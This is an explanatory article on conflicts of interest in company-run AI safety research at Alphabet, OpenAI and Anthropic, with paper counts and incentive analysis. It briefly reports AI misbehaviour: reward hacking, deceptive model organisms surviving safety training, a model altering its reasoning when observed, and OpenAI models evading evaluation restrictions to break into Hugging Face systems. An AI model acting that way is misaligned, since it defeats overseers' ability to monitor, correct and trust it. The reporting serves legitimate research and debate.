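# Company labs and self-driving car programmes in AI safety research, and their conflicts of interest

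## When does company involvement in safety research create a conflict of interest?

AI safety research is work on preventing harm from AI systems, such as crashes of automated cars and misbehaviour by general-purpose models. Much of it is done by the companies that build and sell those systems, or at universities with their funding. A company knows its product better than most outsiders do and can fix a fault as soon as its researchers find one. But it also earns more when the product looks safe. Medical researchers have debated since the 1980s how to treat findings from research that companies conduct or fund, and most of their terms also apply to AI.

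### Cars and general-purpose models

People who work on the safety of automated cars try to prevent collisions. They study how often the cars crash, how badly, and whether human drivers would have done better on the same roads. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automated cars by how much of the driving they do themselves. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, explains the levels. Level 2 systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise, need a driver who stays alert and can take over at any moment. A Level 3 car drives itself in specified conditions but still needs someone in the driver's seat who will take over on request. A Level 4 system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving without human supervision, but only under certain conditions. A Level 5 car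 would drive itself under all conditions, but no such car exists.

General-purpose models, such as Google's Gemini, write text and computer code and answer questions on almost any subject, so their possible harms are harder to list in advance. A model might give dangerous instructions to someone who wants to hurt people, or take actions that nobody authorised. Alignment is the part of safety research that aims to make an AI system act as its developers and users intend. Researchers also study misuse, because a model that obeys a malicious user is still dangerous.

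Safety research on general-purpose models leaves more to the researcher's judgement than research on self-driving cars. A car crash leaves damage that an outsider can inspect, but with a general-purpose model, somebody first has to decide what counts as misbehaviour and write a test for it.

### Google, Waymo and Google DeepMind

One corporate group, Alphabet, includes both an AI laboratory and a self-driving car company. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009. In 2014 it bought DeepMind, an AI laboratory, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023). Google's leaders then made Alphabet the parent company of Google and its sister businesses. The car project left Google's experimental X laboratory in 2016 and became a separate company, Waymo. Waymo has since taken money from outside investors, but Alphabet remains its largest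 shareholder, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *Waymo估值升至1400亿美元 自动驾驶龙头获资本青睐* (2026).

In its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), Alphabet lists its subsidiary Waymo under "Other Bets", its name for all the businesses outside Google. Alphabet reports part of its advanced AI research separately from both, at the parent-company level, because that research produces models for the whole group.

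Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research team. In *Google DeepMind*, Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis, who runs the merged laboratory, told employees that the new unit would build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly" and that its research would help power the next generation of Google's products. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, reported the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind its competitors. Together, these accounts describe a laboratory whose managers are responsible both for finding a model's faults and for releasing it.

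A year later Google moved its Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind. Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that he wanted them "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". This probably helps them, because they see a model earlier and have a better chance of changing it. But it also places them under the people who have to deliver the model. It isn't clear from the organisation chart which effect is larger.

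Common ownership also matters because a paper from Waymo about Google DeepMind, or the reverse, would not be an outside opinion. Alphabet owns both, but a reader could easily miss the connection because they are different organisations with different products. In March 2026, Alphabet's finance chief described a single research foundation beneath the group's businesses and named both Waymo and Google DeepMind.

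### Primary and secondary interests

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from Dennis Thompson's *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993). In Thompson's account, professionals have a conflict of interest when their circumstances tend to give a secondary interest too much influence over decisions that should serve a primary one. Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, quotes his examples of primary interests, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research, and of a secondary interest, such as financial gain. In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine adopted nearly the same definition in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, but required only that circumstances create a risk of undue influence, not that they tend to produce it.

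In AI safety research, the primary interest is an accurate account of whether and how a system harms people. Sales, share prices and salaries are secondary interests. Promotion and prestige are too, so even a professor who has never taken company money has secondary interests. Policies concentrate on money mainly because it is easier to measure and regulate. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, adds that most secondary interests are legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

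By this definition, a conflict of interest arises from a person's situation, whether or not they give way to it, so having one doesn't reflect on their character. Researchers still tend to hear an accusation, and a common reply is "I would never let money sway me." The National Academies committee answered that people can be influenced without noticing, and that outsiders can almost never establish a person's motives, certainly not without prying into their private life.

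The better reply is that people should ignore a researcher's finances and judge the results. Thompson answers that most people who depend on a finding can't judge it, and that those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. Honest results may also not be accepted if they come from a compromised setting. This seems right for a ten-year drug trial. It has less force where a competent outsider can check the result within a week, so any assessment should consider separately whether the result can be checked.

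Conflicts also vary in severity, which Thompson and the committee both judge by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the researcher's freedom to make decisions that nobody reviews. Researchers who follow a standard method have less room to make errors that suit their interests. By that measure, a researcher who designs a new test for deception in a language model has more room than one who measures a stopping distance, even if the same company pays both. The possible harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the finding will affect, and whether anyone independent can hold the researcher to account.

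### Conflict, bias, error and fraud

In a hypothetical case, a carmaker pays a university laboratory to test the brakes of a new model. The laboratory's director also consults for the carmaker. After a series of runs, she reports that the car takes an average of 40 metres to stop from 100 kilometres per hour.

The conflict of interest begins when the two sides sign the contract, before anyone has driven the car. It exists even if the researcher's figure of 40 metres is exactly right and three other laboratories later get the same result. The first readers of her report would still have had reason to be cautious, even though their caution turned out to be unnecessary.

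Now suppose the true figure is 43 metres. The gap could be due to error, such as a speed sensor that read slightly high, so that the car was going slower than the director believed. A laboratory with no company money could make the same mistake, and a faulty sensor could equally have made the brakes look worse. Bias pushes results in one direction. The director might test on fresh tyres because worn ones "add noise", and discard the longest stop as a driver's slip but keep the shortest. She may sincerely believe that each choice is right. Fraud requires intent, as when someone invents runs or alters the readings. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* rates unintentional bias as potentially the more serious threat, because people who are biased in this way don't know that their behaviour has changed.

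Defensible statistical choices can make benefits easier to report than harms, without anyone fabricating anything. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares the statistical thresholds in studies involving researchers at Meta, Facebook's owner. In a study of benefits to users' well-being, researchers accepted results with p below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than one time in ten. In studies of possible harm around the 2020 US election, researchers instead applied a correction for having tested many outcomes at once. One result, a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, had a p-value of 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it. The researchers therefore treated it as not significant, although it would have counted as an effect under the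 rule for benefits. Correcting for many tests is good practice, and the contrast doesn't prove that anyone chose a threshold to suit Meta.

### Six questions about a study's independence

A reader can learn a lot about a study's independence by asking who chose the question, who paid for the work, who controls the data or access to the model, and who can edit or block publication. It also helps to ask what jobs, shares or personal ties connect the researchers to the company, and whether an outsider can repeat the work.

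A conflict of interest can arise when a company chooses the research question. If a carmaker's contract with a university laboratory specifies a dry track, the laboratory can measure accurately and still learn nothing about how the car performs in rain. The carmaker might also fund research on drivers' reaction times, a legitimate subject that is convenient for the company. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial distraction" and cite Coca-Cola's funding of research on inactivity as a cause of obesity. Journal reviewers will rarely catch it, because they see only the study in front of them. Thompson observes that peer review checks particular results better than it checks the direction of a whole field. The university would be in a stronger position if its own engineers or a road-safety regulator had chosen the test conditions.

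The carmaker paid, but the terms of payment also matter. The National Academies committee worried more about fees that raise a researcher's own income than about money that goes to a whole department under the institution's oversight, and more about long-term funding than about a single grant. On both counts, the director's consulting fees are a bigger concern than the research contract. A carmaker can also benefit from its choice of laboratory without pressuring anyone there. If ten laboratories use slightly different methods, and the carmaker funds the one whose method tends to give short stopping distances, the published figure will make the brakes look better than they are even if everyone at that laboratory is honest. This kind of selection is one possible source of the funding effect, in which industry-funded studies favour the funder more often than other studies do.

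If a carmaker supplies the car for a safety test, its engineers may have tuned it first. If only the carmaker can decode the brake computer's records, the laboratory has to trust the data it receives. The laboratory could avoid both problems by buying a car from a dealer and fitting its own instruments. Outsiders who study online platforms or AI models often have no such option, because the company decides what they may see. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe Social Science One, a programme through which Meta gave academics data about Facebook. The academics had already written several papers when it emerged that the dataset lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. There is no sign that Meta intended this, but the researchers had no independent data to check the dataset against.

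The wording of a research contract matters most in the terms on publication. A clause that gives the carmaker 60 days to point out trade secrets does little more than delay the report, but a clause that requires the carmaker's consent to publish can distort the whole literature. Suppose a carmaker commissions five laboratories, and they measure average stopping distances of 38, 39, 41, 42 and 45 metres. The average of the five is 41 metres. If the carmaker lets only the first two publish, readers find an average of 38.5 metres. Both published figures are accurate, but readers cannot know that three reports are missing. For this reason, the committee considered a research contract less risky when a university has reviewed its terms on data access, sponsor review and publication rights.

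Conflicts from jobs, shares and personal ties are often the hardest to see from outside. The director has her consulting fees, one of her doctoral students may hope for a job at the carmaker, and a technician may own a few of its shares. The technician's conflict matters least because he decides little about the design or the analysis. Inside a company lab the ties are stronger and easier to see, because every researcher draws a salary from the firm and many may own part of it. 中财网 reported early talks about a sale of Waymo employees' shares that would value the company at about $140 billion. Employees with shares to sell have a financial interest in the cars appearing safe.

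Disclosure is the standard remedy, but it works less well than one might hope. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found papers whose authors named their industry funding but declared no competing interests. Thompson warns that patients and research subjects sometimes become more trusting after a disclosure, when they should be warier.

The last consideration is whether an outsider can repeat the work. With brakes, this is usually possible. Another laboratory can buy the same model, hire a track and follow a standard procedure, and if it also gets 40 metres, the director's consulting fees no longer give much reason to doubt her number. Outsiders can check some company claims only with the company's help. When IIHS compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, it had to rely on mileage figures that Waymo publishes voluntarily. To repeat tests of a general-purpose model, an outsider needs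 the same version of the model and enough access to run the tests, and the developer controls both. Even a perfect repetition covers only what the first team measured, so repeating a dry-track test would not show how the car stops in the rain.

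## Why is so much AI safety research done inside companies?

Before 2016, much of the public discussion of AI accidents was about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that most academics thought the subject "very fringe". In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues) described the danger as faults that machine-learning researchers could study in existing systems. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain and a fourth at OpenAI, which was then about six months old. The other two were at Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley.

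### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, which leaves out deliberate misuse. Their running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot that learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries things out and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward.

The designers can reward the wrong thing. If they reward the robot only for cleaning, it may knock over a vase to work faster. In the paper's terms, this is a negative side effect. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose.

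Even designers who know what they want may be unable to check for it often enough. A cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but nobody will answer its questions about every object on the floor. Scalable oversight is the problem of getting a system to behave well when people judge its behaviour only occasionally. Safe exploration is the problem of avoiding harm while the system learns by experiment. For example, a robot trying out mopping techniques shouldn't use a wet mop on an electrical socket. Habits that worked in an office may also be dangerous in a factory, a problem researchers call distributional shift.

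The discussion of side effects shows how a vague worry became a research problem. A designer could subtract from the robot's reward a penalty that grows with d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the room's current state and its starting state. But the robot would then try to stop people from changing the room. A better penalty might compare the room with how it would look if the robot had stayed passive. That requires a definition of "passive", and stopping may not be a safe one, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do a lot of damage.

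Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising "empowerment", a measure from information theory of how precisely an agent can control its future surroundings. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone, so the penalty would be small despite the harm the button could do. None of these proposals works as it stands, but each is precise enough for people to test and improve, whatever they believe about superintelligence.

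Companies had their own reasons to care, since a firm whose robots break vases will lose customers. Amodei and colleagues preferred practical cases like this because they thought extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions". This choice was probably good for the field overall, but it limited the agenda to mistakes in design. Their definition of an accident excludes harm caused by a system that does exactly what its designers intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems to real cases, focusing on difficulties that existing frameworks handle poorly.

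### Safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

People who wanted to build highly intelligent AI for humanity's benefit began joining DeepMind in the early 2010s. It gave them more resources and research time than a university could, according to Transformer, and let them work on alignment. OpenAI offered similar freedom at first. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, remembers that there was room for research with no obvious commercial use.

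In 2017 researchers at the two laboratories jointly published a method for learning from human preferences. Its first author, Paul Christiano, had co-written *Concrete Problems* while at Berkeley and had since moved to OpenAI. The method builds on the observation that people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write a formula for it. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picks the better one. A separate model learns from many such choices to predict which clips people will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward.

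The human judges had to look at less than 1% of what the system did, so the method partly addressed the problem of scalable oversight. Reward hacking also occurred: in one test, a robot hand that was meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to succeed.

Researchers now call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). GPT-3 originally just continued whatever text it received. In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to make it follow instructions, and then used the method again in ChatGPT. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) call RLHF the field's most institutionalised way of involving people, but object that it treats people as a training signal.

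A model that does what its user asks is safer in some respects and much easier to sell, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI was paying for safety research or product development. The distinction may not matter when the same work serves both purposes, but it matters more for problems whose solution no customer would notice.

Amodei also moved to OpenAI. In 2021 he, Olah and several other former employees founded Anthropic, which sells the Claude models and runs its own alignment research. OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team in 2024 after both of its leaders left. A company can evidently give safety researchers more resources than any university department could, but it can also withdraw them within a year.

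### Computing power, access, pay and speed

Companies now build almost all of the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies produced 87, or 91.6%, compared with about 90% in 2024. One came from a university alone and five from collaborations between universities and companies. The data come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that selects the models by hand, so they don't cover every model. They also measure who builds models rather than who studies their safety, but safety researchers outside companies will usually have to study a model that a company made.

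Cost is the most obvious reason for the shift. According to Transformer, training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in 2025 required more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Less than a decade earlier, a handful of chips was enough to train a language model. Outsiders can still afford some research. One researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, and putting questions to an existing model is cheap. But a university can't afford to train a frontier model several times, changing one thing each time, to find out which part of the training causes a fault.

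Limited access to models is another obstacle for outside researchers. Developers released 45 of the 95 models through an interface that lets outsiders query the model but not inspect it. They withheld the training code for 80 and made it open source for only four. Stanford HAI warns that this makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results and check safety claims.

A company's own researchers can study a model before its release. They may also be able to examine its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for signs of how it reaches an answer. Outsiders can do this too when developers publish the weights, as many do, but the most capable models are the least transparent. Working at a company doesn't guarantee access either. Some employees told the publication Transformer that they had little more access than academics.

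A company can also study what its users ask and how the model answers, whereas outsiders have to recruit people and pay for their time. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI would have cost $300,000. The researcher had a complete proposal but lost a major grant and couldn't run the study.

Companies also pay more. The average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. Some researchers also find universities too slow. Hilton, who now runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, says that people who expect human-level AI within two years may not want to spend their time writing papers. At a company, they can take a result straight to the colleagues training the next model.

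Philanthropic funding lets some researchers work outside companies. One example, reported by NDTV Profit, is Rishub Jain, who joined DeepMind's safety team in 2023. The following year, he and his colleagues found that people working with AI were only modestly better than AI alone at spotting vulnerabilities in models. Jain wanted to continue the research but his colleagues disagreed, so he left the team and pursued the idea in his own time, partly with computing power he paid for himself. He left DeepMind in May 2026 and has since co-founded a nonprofit, Sampura Research, which has raised $6.5 million.

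A small effect is a good scientific reason to drop a project, though the decision could also be read as a company abandoning safety work that didn't make money. There is no sign that anyone at Google objected on commercial grounds. It matters more that the idea survived because somebody outside the company would fund it.

### What insiders can do, and why some researchers doubt them

Some safety research requires a frontier model. If only the newest systems can deceive the people who test them, a researcher with an older system can't study that deception. Other research requires control over a model's training, or access to the model before release. Often no independent laboratory could do the same work.

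Insiders can also change the product. If researchers at Google DeepMind find that an unreleased model gives dangerous advice, they can ask their colleagues to retrain it or delay the release. An outsider who finds the same fault a month later can publish it and hope that the company responds. The 2017 work on human preferences is good evidence for this advantage. Academics might have invented the method too, but only OpenAI, which helped develop it, could build it into ChatGPT, a product with a vast number of users.

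The argument is weaker where companies created the scarcity. Frontier models are expensive to train whatever a company's policy, but each developer chooses whether to share the weights, the training code or early access. There are good reasons to refuse, such as the risk that criminals will remove a model's safeguards. Still, when a company says only its own staff can study a problem, its own policy is part of the reason.

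Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, think that universities should stop trying to compete at the frontier and concentrate on judging the quality of research and keeping it reproducible. This division of labour is sensible in principle, but they also observe that universities find it increasingly hard to examine or reproduce proprietary systems, which limits how well universities can act as a counterweight to companies.

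Several researchers interviewed for Bo and colleagues' August 2026 study distrust what companies publish. A policy manager at a nonprofit said that much of the evidence comes from companies with "business incentives" to make their models look extremely robust, and thought it "very problematic" that people defer to these companies because they employ the best scientists. Two academics were also concerned about rigour and neutrality. Another two interviewees, one of them in industry, worried about the influence of unregulated commercial organisations on the field.

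Some of the doubts concern ethics. Universities normally require a formal review before their researchers experiment on people, but interviewees said that companies and nonprofits often have no such system. Two interviewees cited Facebook's 2014 "emotional contagion" study, in which researchers altered users' news feeds to see whether this affected their mood.

These opinions come from 17 interviewees, of whom 14 were academics and only one worked in industry. Bo and colleagues also surveyed 93 researchers, but they asked about the value of research on human subjects and the obstacles to it, so the survey doesn't measure how many people in the field distrust company results. The interviewees also didn't show that any particular company finding was wrong.

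Not all the interviewees blamed the companies. One academic argued that companies should make their research "more academic" if they want it to be rigorous. Another interviewee, a technical student, suspected that the AI safety community is prejudiced against traditional academia and believes that little good research comes from it. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that companies have valuable research talent and data on how people use their models.

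### The change of leadership at Google DeepMind

Pressure to release products could undo some of the advantages of working inside a company, and in August 2026 many people asked whether this was happening at Google DeepMind. On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over the running of the laboratory and become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice-president, reporting to Pichai. He is responsible for frontier research, Gemini model development and the Gemini app.

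Hassabis wrote that he wanted time for "the big picture" as human-level AI approached. Pichai gave the same reason for Hassabis's new role, but also told staff they had to "accelerate all this work". Neither mentioned the lab's safety teams.

Google was under commercial pressure at the time. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next flagship model, was behind schedule and that senior researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. Google did not attribute the leadership change to the delays, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

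The effect of the change on the laboratory's priorities is mostly conjecture. Three anonymous engineers told Fortune (2026) that the laboratory was losing some of its independence now that it no longer had its own chief executive. One called it a "small step" in an existing trend. NDTV Profit reported that the handover had raised questions about a greater focus on commercialisation. A Google spokesperson told the outlet that keeping users safe remained the company's top priority.

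Martin Peers, in The Information's *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* (2026), thought the news didn't mean much because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day. Hassabis's own message supports this, since he wrote that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders "for a while". If so, the laboratory's daily work may have changed very little. Its standing within Google may still have fallen, but nobody has shown that the new arrangement altered a safety budget or a release decision.

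Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced his departure on the same day, though Google said the two moves were unconnected. He is starting a company to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Nolan quotes his explanation to the *New York Times* that outside a public company his team could make decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. Dean's testimony is useful because he spent 27 years at Google, although Alphabet is a founding investor in his new company and will supply its computing power.

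A second reorganisation, reported later that month, affects safety work more directly. Google planned to move a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility from Google DeepMind to global affairs, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The move, due in early September, would bring the team closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some employees feared that the team would be less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear that the team would lose access.

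The plan goes against Pichai's 2024 decision to put Responsible AI teams inside the laboratory. The team would no longer answer to the managers who have to deliver Gemini, but the department it would join represents Google to governments, so it has its own interest in making the models look safe. The employees' fears will prove justified if the team stops seeing models early enough to influence their release.

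## Which safety problems do company labs study, and which do they neglect?

A company lab's published papers are a rough record of what it studies, and two groups of researchers have counted them. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked at how three companies try to make models safe before release. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked at how much companies and universities publish about models that people already use. Both groups found that researchers concentrate on a few topics and publish almost nothing on others. It is much harder to tell from the counts whether money explains this pattern.

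### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney and colleagues searched for papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. To qualify, a paper had to appear on a company's website or have a first author who worked there, and it had to help with building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 such papers and sorted each into the best-fitting of 11 categories, based mostly on its title and abstract.

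The largest category, with 31 papers (39%), is human feedback. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and attempts to extend it to answers that people can't easily judge. In one approach, a second model judges the first model's answers against written rules. In another, called debate, two copies of a model criticise each other's reasoning and a person makes the final decision.

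Mechanistic interpretability accounts for 19 papers (24%), most of them from Anthropic. Researchers in this area try to translate the numbers inside a model into concepts that people can understand. In one experiment, they found where a medium-sized language model stored concepts such as deception and unsafe code, and changed its behaviour by strengthening or weakening those concepts.

Ten papers (13%) are about robustness, which means keeping a system working acceptably on unusual inputs, including those an attacker has designed to make it fail. For example, a driverless car that has learned to stop at red octagons may drive past a stop sign of a different shape. Another nine (11%) are about safety evaluations, which test whether a model could do something dangerous, such as help design a biological weapon, and whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully.

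Only 11 papers fall outside these four categories. Three are about AI systems that seek power, and three are about making AI systems honest. Two are about unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, and two are about "safety by design", the search for kinds of AI that are safer from the start, perhaps provably.

The last paper is about model organisms of misalignment. These are models that researchers deliberately build with a fault, such as a habit of deceiving people, to study the fault and test remedies. The name comes from biology, where researchers experiment on mice when they can't experiment on humans. In one AI experiment, models trained to deceive generally kept deceiving after standard safety training.

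Delaney and colleagues found no papers on control, which aims to prevent harm from a model even if it is misaligned. They also found none on multi-agent safety, which covers accidents and abuses that arise when several AI systems interact, such as a collision between two self-driving cars that fail to cooperate.

The count of zero for multi-agent safety is partly due to how the search worked. DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate, and it has a team for game theory and multi-agent research. But the search missed the relevant papers because their titles lacked the right keywords or their first author worked elsewhere. A single paper can also change the small categories a lot, since one more on model organisms would have doubled that total. An earlier version of the study missed some relevant papers because of faulty code, which Delaney and colleagues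 corrected in September 2024.

### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Companies don't publish everything, so Delaney and colleagues also considered three incentives a company might have to do each kind of research. The first is a reputation for safety, which helps to attract customers and staff and which a serious incident would damage. The second is complying with regulations or preparing for rules the company expects. The third is making the product more useful.

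Company labs have all three incentives to study human feedback. A chatbot trained with RLHF is less likely to insult a user and embarrass its maker, or to produce text that the law may prohibit, such as hate speech or advice on committing a crime. The biggest gain is that the chatbot is more useful, because it follows instructions.

These incentives are much stronger for RLHF than for debate, which may need years of work before it helps anyone. Delaney and colleagues therefore expected companies to concentrate on the techniques that would become useful soonest. The 39% figure doesn't show how much of the research addressed the harder problem of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors.

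Companies gain less from studying multi-agent safety, because their reputations are at less risk when the public can't trace harm back to one of them. When a chatbot threatens a user, people know which company made it. But in the "flash crash" of 2010, several trading programs interacted in ways that helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the US stock market, and it's hard to say whose program was to blame. Unclear responsibility also makes effective regulations harder to write. Competing developers might have to test their systems together, which could expose trade secrets or raise antitrust concerns.

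Companies do have a commercial reason to study how their AI agents interact with other companies' agents. They increasingly sell agents that act on a customer's behalf, and these will be worth more if they can deal safely with other agents. The analysis therefore suggests that companies will take more interest in these interactions as their agents spread, at least where failures would annoy their own customers.

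Companies have weak or even negative incentives to research model organisms. News that a company has built a deceptive AI on purpose may alarm the public, and good evidence of deception could lead to new regulation. A court may also be more likely to find a company negligent if its own researchers had documented the danger. The research also does little to improve the product.

Even so, researchers at Anthropic pioneered the method. Delaney and colleagues also suspect that the large number of interpretability papers is partly due to Anthropic's values and history, since customers barely notice such work. Their analysis can't test this because it leaves out company values. They couldn't tell how those values would affect the choice of topics, and they thought profit might matter more as the stakes rose. So the three incentives explain the popularity of human feedback well, but not everything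 that companies chose to study.

### How the predictions have held up

Delaney and colleagues made tentative predictions for the following years. They expected the four large categories to remain active and companies to do somewhat more research on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. They saw no strong new incentive for companies to study model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design. They also thought researchers would increasingly use AI to help with safety research.

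A proper test would repeat the count on papers from 2025 and 2026, using the same 11 categories. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI and six from Meta, but it describes these as "some outputs", so the lists can't be used to measure how any category's share has changed.

According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Google DeepMind had a "Loss of Control" team by 2025 that worked on control and alignment evaluations. This fits the prediction that work on control would grow. DeepMind also had engineers working on automated alignment research, and it still had an interpretability team. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint pilot alignment evaluation.

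Some evidence supports the prediction about honesty too. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it reported how well people could monitor the reasoning that the model writes down as it works. Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and the model altered its explanations when it detected that it was being observed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. OpenAI also reported that the proportion of misaligned outcomes in one internal test of computer use fell from 18.8% to 3.4%. By publishing the unfavourable result as well as the favourable one, OpenAI showed that it is studying honesty seriously enough to find unwelcome results.

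Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take more interest in power-seeking once their systems started to show it. In July 2026, OpenAI models got round the restrictions of an internal evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whether or not this counts as power-seeking, it gives OpenAI an immediate reason to study the subject. Any resulting papers would be too recent to show a trend.

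The prediction about safety by design looks right so far. Agent foundations, one branch of safety by design, tries to define concepts such as agency and intelligence mathematically. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that agent foundations' share of safety papers across the whole field fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The share for interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% to 32.5%, while the combined share for robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. These figures include universities, and the shares are unstable for years with fewer than 50 papers. The number of interpretability papers may also have risen while their share fell, so the figures don't contradict the prediction that companies would keep working on interpretability.

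Multi-agent safety research seems to have stayed rare, at least for a while. Strauss and colleagues, using a different search, found research on the safety of AI agents notably absent from company publications up to March 2025. The prediction about model organisms is harder to fault, because Delaney and colleagues allowed that Anthropic might continue such research even against its commercial interests.

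### Research on models after release

Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out research on systems that companies had already released, while Strauss and colleagues included it. This post-deployment research is necessary because a model's behaviour depends on who is using it and what other software surrounds it. For example, a product that another business builds on a developer's model may lack the safeguards of the developer's own chatbot.

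Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from six leading American universities. Of these, 1,178 were about safety and reliability, with 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

Many of the papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues used fractional authorship, which gives each institution credit in proportion to its share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI and the paper has been cited 100 times, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper and 50 citations.

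After this adjustment, the universities had 3,578 papers on generative AI and the companies had 1,527. (One sentence in the paper reverses these numbers, but its table is clear.) The companies nevertheless had more citations, 119,845 to the universities' 78,858, or an average of 78 per paper compared with 22. Google DeepMind alone had 69,453, more than the four most-cited universities combined. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities.

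OpenAI's total should be higher still, because the data omit one of its papers, which has about 13,000 citations. But citations measure attention, and a paper that describes the method behind a famous product will attract plenty of it. Citations are good evidence that companies influence what other researchers work on, but not that company papers are better.

Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "hospital", "misinformation" and "persuasion" to find research on high-stakes uses and risks. They found 217 academic papers (6% of academic papers on generative AI) and 67 corporate ones (4% of corporate papers on generative AI). The table shows the count in each area as a share of the group's total.

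| Area | Academic papers | Share of all academic | Corporate papers | Share of all corporate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Behavioural | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Commercial uses | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

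The rows add up to slightly more than the totals, perhaps because some papers match more than one list of words. The keyword search also misses papers on flattery that never use the word "sycophancy", and it includes any paper that mentions hospitals, even if the researchers didn't study a system in use.

The 4% is a share of all papers on generative AI, most of which aren't about safety. The researchers' table therefore doesn't show what their own summary, *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (AI Disclosures Project, 2025), claims, which is that 96% of corporate "safety" outputs stop at concerns that arise before release. Many of the high-stakes papers aren't about safety either, including 74% of the medical ones.

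### Do the counts show a commercial motive?

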